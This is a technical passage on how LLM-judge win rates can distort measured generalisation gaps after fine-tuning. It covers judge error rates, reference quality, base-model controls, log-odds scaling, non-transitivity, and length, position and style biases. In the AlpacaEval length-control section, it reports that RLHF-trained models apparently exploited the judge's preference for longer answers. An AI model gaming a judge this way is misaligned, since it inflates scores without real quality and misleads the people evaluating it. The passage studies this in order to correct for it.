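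In the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B, the SFT model had the higher win rate on Reddit and the PPO model had the higher one on news. If the judge, GPT-5-nano, was better than chance in both domains and had the same error rates for both models within each domain, people would have ranked the models the same way it did. A judge that was harsher or less accurate on news, but equally so for both models, therefore couldn't have caused the reversal. Apart from sampling error, either PPO really did better on news or the judge's mistakes depended on which model wrote the summary.

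### Errors that depend on the tested model

A judge whose error rates differ between two systems can reverse a small difference between them. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity that compares the old and new versions of a product. The new version's true success rate is 65%, up from 63%. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version, it reports a decline of 0.25 points.

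Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen when scored against the answer key, but Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind and Gemma 4 put it 11.5 points behind. The judges accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 98% of Qwen's. Favouritism towards related models can't explain this, since Gemma 4 underrated a model from its own family.

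*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did find favouritism. The study took 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake and rejects a right answer when its own is wrong. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and to understate that of stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and tested model. If the same pattern applied to a single model whose answers got worse on new material, the judge's marks would understate the drop.

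Lee and colleagues found a milder effect on rankings. They calculated win rates for six chatbots from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, and from an LLM judge's verdicts on the same pairs of answers. They did this for 100 random selections of the data. Gemini-3-Flash's raw win rates never reproduced the full human ranking, but on average they put only one of the 15 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. GPT-4.1's raw win rates reproduced the full ranking in 86 of the 100 selections. Error rates that were the same for every chatbot would preserve the order on average, so the Gemini result suggests that its error rates differ between chatbots. However, the selections overlap heavily, so one chance error in the full dataset could appear in all of them.

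### Errors that depend on the subject

The table uses Fiedler's figures to compare Gemma 3's accuracy across subjects, as scored by the answer key and the two judges.

| Subject | Answer key | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 73.8% | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Biology | 76.6% | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| Law | 33.4% | 72.3% | 48.0% |
| Engineering | 39% | 47.6% | 24.2% |

Fiedler compares the two models within each subject. If we compare the subjects instead, the true drop from maths to law is 40.4 points, but the drop measured with Mistral Large as the judge is 5.3. On a separate third of the questions, this judge accepted 49% of Gemma 3's wrong answers in maths and 72% in law. With constant error rates, the gap formula would reduce the 40.4 points to about 16. The lower specificity in law removes about 15 more, which leaves a predicted drop of 1 or 2 points. The measured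 drop is slightly higher, presumably because the error rates are estimated from a few hundred questions.

Gemma 4 makes a different mistake in engineering, where it accepted only 48% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 88% in maths. Its verdicts show a drop in accuracy of 46.8 points from maths to engineering, when the true drop is about 35. In biology, both judges get the direction of the change wrong. Gemma 3 is 2.8 points more accurate there than in maths, but Mistral Large's verdicts show a drop of 7.7 points and Gemma 4's show a drop of 4.3.

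Nobody had fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the maths questions for this study, so maths and law aren't ID and OOD sets in the usual sense. The judges were also checking for correct reasoning, and they may make different mistakes when they compare two summaries. But researchers calculate a generalisation gap with the same subtraction, and here the answer key shows how wrong the result can be.

### Error rates can change when the judge doesn't

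Sensitivity and specificity are averages over comparisons that vary in difficulty. In their main analysis, Lee and colleagues assume that both rates stay the same when the test data changes, because the judge and its instructions stay the same. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail if length, style or the type of prompt affects the verdicts. A decline in the evaluated model's performance alone can also break it.

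Suppose a judge is right on 95% of clear comparisons and 60% of close ones. On both the ID and OOD test sets, 30 of every 100 comparisons are close, and people split these evenly between model and reference. Overall, people prefer the model on 60% of ID prompts and 40% of OOD prompts. A larger share of the model's wins are therefore close on the OOD set, and a larger share of its losses are clear. As a result, sensitivity falls from 86% on the ID set to 82% on the OOD set, and specificity rises from 82% to 86%, even though the judge's accuracy on each kind of comparison is the same on both sets.

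The judge's win rates are 59% and 41%, a gap of 18 points. Someone who measured the error rates on the ID set and assumed they were constant would expect a gap of less than 14 points. In this example, the change in error rates brings the reported gap closer to the human gap of 20 points. So constant error rates aren't always the best case, and a change in them doesn't necessarily mean that the judge handles the new material badly.

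Epidemiology has the same problem when a test works differently in the groups being compared. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food-safety agency (EFSA), calls this differential misclassification. Errors that are equally likely in both groups are non-differential, and with some exceptions they make an effect look smaller. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated differential errors with tests that never gave a false positive. When sensitivity was 97.5% in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, the typical estimate of the odds ratio was 9% too high. When the two sensitivities were swapped, it was 4% too low.

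### Random error and bias

A test set is a sample of prompts, so the measured win rate also has random error. If the judge's expected win rate is $p$, the win rate measured on $n$ prompts has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and its margin of error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Bias is the difference between $p$ and $\theta$, and it stays the same however large $n$ is. EFSA describes bias as error that would remain "even in an infinitely large study".

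In case (a), the judge's gap is 12 points and the human gap is 20. With 100 prompts in each set, the margin of error is again about 13 points, so the 95% interval includes the true value. With 10,000 prompts in each set, the margin is about 1.3 points and the interval is roughly 11 to 13. The larger test measures the judge's preferences more precisely, so the wrong answer looks more certain. The same happened with single win rates when Lee and colleagues simulated their example judge on 1,000 items. The usual 95% interval almost never contained the human value, except at the few win rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel.

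Averaging repeated verdicts from the same judge doesn't help much either. Fiedler averaged five runs of Mistral Large on every test answer, which reduces the noise in its verdicts, but the biology comparison still had the wrong sign.

Researchers can still bound the bias if they know roughly how much the error rates could have changed. The two weights in the rearranged formula, $\theta_{\text{OOD}}$ and $1-\theta_{\text{OOD}}$, sum to 1, so changes in the error rates can shift the judge's gap by no more than the larger of the two changes. Schultzberg derives this bound for product comparisons. Suppose the judge's gap is 12 points, $J$ is 0.6 on the ID set, and neither error rate differs by more than 5 points between the ID and OOD sets. The human gap is then between $(12-5)/0.6$ and $(12+5)/0.6$, or about 12 to 28 points.

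For Schultzberg's chatbot example, with a possible change of 3 points, the same calculation gives a range from a decline of 3.8 points to an improvement of 3.2, so we can't tell from the judge's result whether the chatbot got better or worse. Narrowing this range requires human labels from both sides of the comparison. These labels can also be used to correct the estimate.

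## How the reference answer and the test set change what a win means

A generalisation gap can mislead even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a model summarises Reddit posts and news articles equally well, and the judge agrees with people about every pair of summaries. If hurried posters wrote the Reddit references and careful editors wrote the news references, the model will win less often on news. A win rate measures how a model's answers compare with a particular set of references, and the ID and OOD sets have different references.

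### Where the references come from

The Reddit references are the short summaries, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), that people add to their own posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, prepared the version of the Reddit dataset that Kirk and colleagues used. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reduce the effect of length differences. The news references are bullet-point highlights from the websites of CNN and the Daily Mail.

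In the 2020 study, paid raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7. The references, which were the articles' highlights, averaged 5.54, while the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. Those sentences were about 50% longer, which helped them cover more, but they still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length. The result surprised the researchers, so they checked the raters' work. In 20 of 143 cases, the rater had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the highlights were written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters were being reasonable and that using the highlights as references is "potentially problematic".

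Weak news references would raise a model's win rate on news and hide part of a real drop in performance. But the Reddit references aren't strong either. Raters gave only 23% of them full marks, and 61% of the time preferred a small model's summary to the reference, after the model had been trained on human feedback. We can't tell from these ratings which references are easier to beat, because the raters had different instructions for each set. For news, the researchers told them to care less about fluency, since the references had started as bullet points.

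The two sets also differ in length. The largest model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit with human feedback wrote news summaries averaging 175 characters, while the references averaged 314. The researchers thought this difference made direct comparison difficult, so they used ratings instead of win rates for news. Later studies returned to pairwise comparisons with the same highlights. Part of the drop they measured may come from models that still write at Reddit length, which only some readers of news summaries would mind.

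For question answering, Karouzos and colleagues used as the reference whichever of two answers from a Reddit forum people had preferred, which may still be a poor answer. In one of their examples, a cook asks whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, and whether green beans would work instead. The reference answer recommends potatoes. Llama-3.1-8B beat the cooking references 61.37% of the time before any fine-tuning.

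Their judge preferred the teacher model's summaries in 96.5% of 200 sampled news pairs. This fits the human ratings from 2020, which also suggest that the news highlights are easy to improve on. But nobody ran the same check on Reddit references, so the result doesn't show how the two sets compare.

Using the same model to write the references for every test set doesn't solve the problem. In the instruction-following experiments by Kirk and colleagues, text-davinci-003 wrote all the references, but it may have written worse ones for the multi-step prompts of Sequential Instructions. The request that generated those prompts also asked for outputs of under 100 words, which is a tight limit for a history of the Cold War that also explains its outcome and significance. If the references kept to that limit, a model that wrote fuller answers would have beaten them more easily. RLHF models tend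 to write longer answers than other models, so this could partly explain why RLHF's win rate dropped only slightly on that set.

### Untuned models as a control

A base model has had no fine-tuning on Reddit that could fail to transfer to news. If its win rate is also lower on news, something else must be responsible. Karouzos and colleagues tested both of their base models before training them:

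| Base model | Reddit | News | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 41.78% | 39.14% | 2.64 |

Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit left Llama with a gap of 23.50 points, which looks like a failure to generalise. But the gap was larger before training, and training on Reddit raised the win rate on news by more than the win rate on Reddit. Subtracting the base model's win rates from the published results for source-only training gives the following gains, in percentage points:

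| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Reddit | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 14.60 | 20.11 |
| DPO | 44.90 | 42.13 |
| KTO | 36.09 | 35.14 |
| ORPO | 15.99 | 19.34 |
| GRPO | 17.60 | 42.82 |
| PPO | −0.67 | 43.73 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that DPO, KTO and ORPO specialise too much in Reddit. Relative to the base model, however, almost all of the improvement from DPO and KTO carried over to news, and ORPO improved more on news than on Reddit. GRPO and PPO are the unusual cases, since they gained far more on news than on the material they were trained on.

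The control has a weakness, because the news test can't simply be 29 points harder for every model. OLMo lost less than 3 points on the same articles, with the same references and judge. Llama may often have continued the article instead of summarising it, since base models continue text and the average news prompt is 760 tokens long, against 310 for Reddit. Any training that taught it to stop and summarise would then have produced a large gain on news, whatever the quality of the summaries. Someone could check this by reading a hundred of the base model's outputs.

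OLMo's small gap of 4.05 points is weak evidence that SFT generalises well, because SFT on Reddit produced little improvement that could carry over to news. It raised OLMo's Reddit win rate by only 1.3 points and left its news win rate at about 39%.

Base models also help to explain the negative gaps of 6 to 8 points that PPO and GRPO produced for Llama in question answering, because the untuned Llama was already 6.78 points better on cooking. The paper suggests instead that methods based on exploration handle small shifts more easily. Untuned OLMo also had a negative gap in the safety test, which has no references. It gave safe responses to 35.94% of cybercrime requests and 48.22% of requests about violence, a gap of −12.28 points, and all four PPO versions of OLMo had gaps within a point of that.

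### Training on news and testing on Reddit

Unfamiliar material alone does not explain the drop, because two models trained only on news did better on Reddit. One of Karouzos and colleagues' baselines was Llama after SFT on news articles and their highlights. It won on 54.90% of news articles and 66.20% of Reddit posts, a difference of 11.30 points. The SFT model trained only on the teacher's news summaries won on 83.37% of news articles and 95.70% of Reddit posts. The paper lists this as a gap of 12.33 points because it always subtracts the news result from the Reddit result, but news was the familiar domain for this model, so the gap is a gain on unfamiliar material.

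Llama's win rate was lower on news whether SFT had used Reddit or news. The articles may be harder to summarise, the references may be harder to beat, or the judge may be harsher on news. Suppose the news test lowers every model's win rate by $d$ points and unfamiliar material lowers it by $f$ points. The model trained on Reddit scored 23.5 points lower on news than on Reddit, so $d + f = 23.5$. The model trained on news scored 11.3 points lower on news, so $d - f = 11.3$. Solving these gives $d = 17.4$ and $f = 6.1$. On this estimate, the news test itself accounts for about three quarters of the Reddit-trained model's drop.

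The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two effects simply add up. If they did, a model trained on both kinds of text would have a gap of 17.4 points, but the actual gap was 4.25. Still, the news-trained models are good evidence that not all of the 23.5 points reflect a failure to generalise. They also avoid the main problem with the base model, because SFT had taught them to write summaries.

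### Equal losses in quality, unequal losses in points

Even with equally good references, gaps are hard to compare between models that start from different win rates. A model that wins 95% of the time has few close contests to lose, so its answers can get much worse before the win rate moves far. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores, makes this precise. It gives each competitor a quality $\gamma$ and sets the probability that A beats B to

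$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\gamma_A - \gamma_B)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If A and its opponent are equally good, A's win rate is 50%. If A then loses one unit of quality, its win rate falls to 27%, a drop of 23 points. The same one-unit loss lowers a 92% win rate to 81%, a drop of 11 points, and lowers a 98% win rate by about 3 points.

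To undo the curve, one converts a win rate $W$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{W}{1-W}$, which under this model equals the difference in quality between the tested model and the reference. Karouzos and colleagues report gaps only in percentage points. The last column below is calculated from their win rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
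| None (base model) | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 | 1.46 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 | 0.96 |
| DPO on Reddit | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 | 1.86 |
| SFT with pseudo-labelled news | 95.70% | 83.37% | 12.33 | 1.49 |
| DPO with pseudo-labelled news | 95.79% | 78.50% | 17.29 | 1.83 |

Pseudo-labelling roughly halved the SFT gap between the domains in percentage points, but the gap grew from 0.96 to 1.49 in log-odds. For DPO, the gap appears to shrink by 14 points but barely changes in log-odds. Pseudo-labelling raised the win rate on news on either scale, but it narrowed the gap only in points.

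Percentage points are more useful than log-odds to someone who wants to know how many readers out of 100 would get a summary worse than the reference. The conversion to log-odds also assumes that the difference in quality between the model and the reference is the same on every prompt. If a model is instead two units better than the reference on half the prompts and two units worse on the other half, it wins 50% of the time. If it then loses one unit on every prompt, its win rate falls to 39%, a drop of 11 points, while the formula predicts a drop of 23. Log-odds are also less precise near 100%, where a few verdicts can change them a lot. When the larger gap depends on the scale, as it does for SFT, we can't tell from the win rates alone which model lost more quality.

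The choice of reference also affects the gap between models. On news, the SFT model with pseudo-labelling had a win rate 47 points higher than the one trained on Reddit. The teacher's summaries beat the original references 96.5% of the time. If they had been the references instead, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the same two sets of summaries would have won about 15% and 2% of the time, a gap of only 13 points.

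### Head-to-head comparison

Let $m$ be the quality of the tested model's answers and $r$ the quality of the references. In log-odds, the gap is

$$(m_{\text{ID}} - r_{\text{ID}}) - (m_{\text{OOD}} - r_{\text{OOD}}) = (m_{\text{ID}} - m_{\text{OOD}}) - (r_{\text{ID}} - r_{\text{OOD}}).$$

Researchers want to measure the fall in the model's own quality, the first bracket on the right, but their measurement also includes the change in the references. More prompts won't separate the two, because the judge only compares answers to the same prompt, never a Reddit summary with a news summary.

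A head-to-head comparison doesn't depend on the reference answers. If model A beats model B more often on the OOD set than on the ID set, A held up better than B. Kirk and colleagues tried this because they suspected that their reference-based gaps were missing something. On AlpacaEval, where those gaps were about equal, the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were each about 3.5 points higher than on the ID set. The researchers take this to mean that both generalise better than SFT even there.

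The uneven scale can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose model A's win rate against the references falls from 50% to 40%, and model B's falls from 20% to 10%. Both drop 10 points, but under the Bradley–Terry model, A's head-to-head win rate against B rises from 80% to 86% because B lost more quality.

A reference can also fail to separate two models when its quality is too far from both of theirs. Suppose A's summary is slightly better than B's on every article, and the reference is much better than both on half the articles and much worse on the rest. A and B each beat the reference 50% of the time, yet A beats B every time. Something like this may have happened in Nath and colleagues' experiment. DRDO beat DPO on 81% of news articles, although their win rates against the human-written summaries (47% and 41%) would normally predict about 56%. However, the judge used the human summary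 as a guide when comparing DRDO with DPO, so the two tests weren't quite the same.

The 3.5-point shift is weak evidence. AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts, and with that many in both sets, the random choice of prompts alone would give the change a margin of error of up to about 5 points. RLHF and best-of-16 moved by the same amount, which strengthens the evidence, but both were compared with the same SFT answers. If those answers happened to be poor on AlpacaEval, both win rates would rise together.

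Head-to-head results also show only which model's performance fell more. If models A and B both get much worse on news by the same amount, A's win rate against B will not change. To find out whether either model is good enough for news, a developer has to compare it with a fixed standard.

### When the opponent changes the result

Replacing the reference with another model works well only if the choice of opponent has little effect on the win rate. If a judge's preferences are non-transitive, so that it prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, A can look strong against B and weak against C for reasons that have little to do with overall quality.

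*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models and the AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair of models twice in each order. The researchers then ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the fixed opponent. Only four models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Between any two rankings, 61% of the models kept their position on average. Exact position is a strict test because a tiny change can make two closely matched models swap places, but leaderboards with a fixed opponent publish these exact positions.

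The underlying differences in win rates can be small. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A 4-point discrepancy doesn't matter much between clearly unequal models, but it is as large as the shift that Kirk and colleagues found on AlpacaEval.

Xu and colleagues also counted contradictions on individual prompts, for four groups of three models:

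| Judge | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98% | 8.45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.87% | 22.86% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when all three models were about equally good. This matters for generalisation studies, which often compare models trained from the same base with similar data. But the contradiction rates include mild cases, such as when the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie. When the researchers stopped treating very close preferences as ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.86%. The overall win rates contained no complete cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, except when the researchers used a single verdict per pair in a random order.

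Changing the judge's prompt did little to reduce contradictions. With three similar models, the standard prompt produced contradictions on 68 of the roughly 800 instructions. A checklist of criteria reduced this to 64, while asking the judge to reason before choosing raised it to 153. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the improvement from prompts as limited, and proposes removing contradictory preferences from a judge's training data.

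As a remedy, Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to combine the results into one score per model. With both methods adjusted for answer length, the tournament's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena was 96.4%, a modest improvement on the already high 95.0% achieved with a fixed opponent. A tournament needs many more comparisons, so they also designed a version that matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength.

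A generalisation study could run one tournament on the ID set and another on the OOD set, with the base model and the references as competitors alongside the training methods. With six methods, each tournament would have 28 pairs. The scores from the two tournaments would have no common zero, so researchers couldn't directly subtract a method's score on Reddit from its score on news. But they could compare its lead over the base model, or over SFT, across the two sets, and check whether the result changes when they leave out one opponent.

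## Length, position, style and self-preference in verdicts

A tournament makes the result depend less on any one opponent, but the same judge still decides every comparison. If that judge is biased towards long answers, a model that writes them will do well against every opponent. Researchers have found four common biases in judges: towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, certain styles, and text from the judge itself or a related model.

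A bias of this kind distorts the generalisation gap only if its effect differs between the two test sets. On the log-odds scale, let $q$ be the difference in quality between the model's answers and the references, $d$ the difference in some other feature, such as length, and $\beta$ the weight the judge gives to that feature. If the effects add up, the gap in log-odds is

$$(q_{\text{ID}} - q_{\text{OOD}}) + (\beta_{\text{ID}}\, d_{\text{ID}} - \beta_{\text{OOD}}\, d_{\text{OOD}}).$$

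The second bracket is the judge's contribution, and it is zero when the model gets the same undeserved bonus on both sets. In percentage points, the bonus cancels only partly, but the error is small. A bonus of 0.5 in log-odds turns win rates of 60% and 40% into 71% and 52%, so a 20-point gap becomes 19 points. Features such as length and style cause larger errors, because the model and the reference writers both write differently in different domains.

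### Length

AlpacaEval, whose instructions Kirk and colleagues used as an OOD set, is also a public leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers didn't adjust for length at first because people in their data also preferred longer answers. But once the leaderboard was public, it turned out that models could gain far more from length with this judge than they probably could have with people.

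Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

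The first two symbols, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$, stand for the general strength of the two models. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph matters less than the first. The last term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. The calculation has three steps:

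1. Fit the regression to all the models on the leaderboard together, to estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the probability of a win on each instruction, and average the predictions.

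To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Style of answer | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Concise | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Detailed | 24.6% | 23.2% |
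| Claude 2.1 | Concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Length control almost removed the effect for Mixtral, but it only reduced the change in Claude 2.1's score from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining change may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out things readers want.

The leaderboard also moved closer to human opinion, with its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rising from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. One older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, and Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers. More generally, outputs optimised against a judge can win without being better.

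Length seems to affect the verdicts of judges from 2025 and 2026 less, but the size of the effect depends on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) studied 21 judges released between 2024 and 2026 and found that the correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-bench pairs was below 0.011 for every judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used a padding test with a fixed piece of harmless filler text. On its scale, the bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and about 0.13 for the recent MiniMax models.

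The padding test is better evidence about length itself, because filler adds no content. The correlation across ordinary answers would be near zero if a judge scored longer answers higher on some prompts and lower on others. Norman and colleagues also warn that their result comes from a single set of judging instructions and doesn't show that the bias has disappeared. Neither study tested GPT-5-nano, the judge Karouzos and colleagues used.

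#### Length and the generalisation gap

Length bias is a particular concern when a model trained on Reddit is tested on news, because its summaries may be much shorter than the news references.

The AlpacaEval results give a rough idea of how much such a mismatch could affect win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won 22.9% of the time before length control and 41.9% afterwards, so their length lowered the log-odds of winning by about 0.89. If a model won 50% of the time on Reddit, where its summaries matched the references in length, but its news summaries were short enough to incur the same penalty, its win rate on news would fall to 29% from length alone. This estimate comes from a judge of the GPT-4 generation, and a newer one would probably penalize short answers less.

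Removing the whole effect of length isn't always right either, because a longer summary can cover more of the article. A model that still writes at Reddit length has failed to adapt to news, and length control would remove that real failure from the gap along with the judge's bias. The gaps with and without length control measure different things, so it makes sense to publish both.

Researchers can calculate a length-controlled gap by fitting the regression separately on the ID and OOD verdicts, so that the judge's weight on length can differ, and subtracting the two predicted win rates. This is less reliable when almost all of the model's news summaries are shorter than the references, because the regression must then predict verdicts for pairs of equal length from data with hardly any such pairs. The difficulty of each instruction is also hard to estimate from a handful of models, whereas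 AlpacaEval had more than 120.

### Position

There are two ways to measure position bias, and both require the judge to see each pair in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The tilt is how far the share of verdicts favoring the first answer is from 50%.

Norman and colleagues found tilts on MT-bench ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models generally had smaller tilts, but GPT-5.4 had a tilt of 8.3 points, compared with 1.3 for the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 12.5. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, Yang and colleagues measured flip rates of 32% for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax judges.

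Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, but it was also the most consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts does little for accuracy either. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that one verdict from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time and a majority of five was right 48.2% of the time, because the repeated verdicts nearly always shared the same mistakes.

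#### Random order or both orders

Suppose a judge compares a model's answer with a reference answer on 100 prompts. Whatever the order, it prefers the model's answer on 55 and the reference on 25, and on the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first. The model's win rate is 75% if its answer always comes first and 55% if it always comes second. When researchers choose the order at random for each prompt, as Karouzos and colleagues did, the expected win rate is 65%, and position favors neither answer on average.

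The 20 order-dependent verdicts are still there, but they have become coin tosses. With these same prompts and answers, a new random order would usually give a win rate anywhere from 61% to 69%. Judging both orders and counting a split verdict as half a win gives exactly 65% every time. If $f$ is the flip rate and $p$ the expected win rate, the variance from sampling $n$ prompts falls from

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{p(1-p) - f/4}{n}.$$

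In the example, judging both orders lowers the margin of error from 9.3 to 8.3 points but takes twice as many verdicts. Using those extra verdicts to judge another 100 prompts in random order would lower it to 6.6 points. Random order is therefore the better use of money when new prompts are cheap. If the test set is fixed, judging both orders is better, and it also shows how many verdicts depended on the order.

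The win rate also depends on how split verdicts are counted. In the example, it is 65% if they count as half a win each, 55% if they count as no win, 69% if they are left out, and 75% if they count as successes, as in a win–tie rate. If the flip rate differs between the ID and OOD sets, the choice of rule changes the gap between their win rates.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids many ties by adding the judge's probability for each verdict across the two orders and choosing the verdict with the highest total. If the judge gives the model's answer a 90% probability in one order and the reference 55% in the other, the totals are 1.35 and 0.65, and the model wins. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this method and a related one for breaking ties reduced the rate of contradictory preferences among groups of answers from 15.22% to 4.40%. The method needs the judge's internal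 probabilities, which most of the companies in the study by Norman and colleagues don't provide.

#### Flip rates that change with the material

Random verdicts also pull a win rate towards 50%, even when no systematic bias remains. The size of this effect can vary between test sets because the flip rate often does. Across 16 judges, Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-bench.

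These benchmarks aren't a matched ID and OOD pair, but they show how large the change can be. For example, people might prefer a model's answers on 90% of prompts in both domains, and the judge might agree with them except when its verdict depends on the order of the answers. If the judge has the flip rates of Llama 3.3 70B and flips are equally common among wins and losses, the model's win rate is 87% on the first set and 80% on the second. Neither randomizing the order nor judging both orders removes this false drop of 7 points.

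### Style and templates

Karouzos and colleagues got their highest win rates on news with pseudo-labelling, but the Llama-3.1-8B models trained on the teacher's summaries with SFT, DPO, KTO or ORPO also wrote much more uniformly.

To measure this, the researchers took 500 prompts and had each model write 16 summaries of each one. They converted the summaries to vectors that represent their meaning and calculated one minus the average similarity between them. A score near 0 means the 16 summaries have nearly the same meaning.

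| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | News win rate | Semantic diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on Reddit | 36.07% | 0.46 |
| SFT on news highlights | 54.90% | 0.30 |
| DPO on Reddit | 58.09% | 0.24 |
| SFT with pseudo-labelled news | 83.37% | 0.07 |
| DPO with pseudo-labelled news | 78.50% | 0.07 |
| GRPO with pseudo-labelled news | 80.19% | 0.25 |

Part of the fall from 0.46 to 0.07 comes from learning to summarise news at all, since SFT on the original highlights already brings the score down to 0.30. Low diversity isn't necessarily bad here, because 16 accurate summaries of one article should have a lot in common. With GRPO, a model can learn from the same teacher and keep more variety, but its win rate is about 3 points lower than with SFT.

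The repetition across different articles is harder to defend. Karouzos and colleagues compared summaries of a piece on food trends, a travel article about the Greek island of Kefalonia, and a column on video technology in football. The DPO model trained on Reddit opened each summary differently, starting the first with direct advice about food fads and the third with Frank Lampard's disallowed goal. The DPO model trained on the teacher's summaries began all three with "The article discusses", then described what "the author" describes, cites or advises, and often what the article recommends or suggests.

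Exact matching found this frame in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled summaries, compared with about 0.2% of both the human references and the summaries by models trained on Reddit. The teacher's rate was 10.5%, so the students reproduced the frame at nearly the same rate. Exact matching misses close variants, so the true share of formulaic summaries is probably higher.

#### Why the win rate misses the template

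Karouzos and colleagues call the collapse "invisible to the LLM judge", because each summary is fluent and well organised when read alone. The problem lies in the averaging, so a better judge wouldn't solve it. Each verdict $v_i$ depends on one prompt, one output and one reference. The judge never evaluates two of the model's summaries together, so it can't detect that one repeats the other. Two models with the same verdict on every article have the same win rate, even if one of them uses a single template throughout.

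The same is true of repeated answers to one prompt. If $a(y)$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $y$ to the reference, the expected win rate on prompt $x$ is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, a(y).$$

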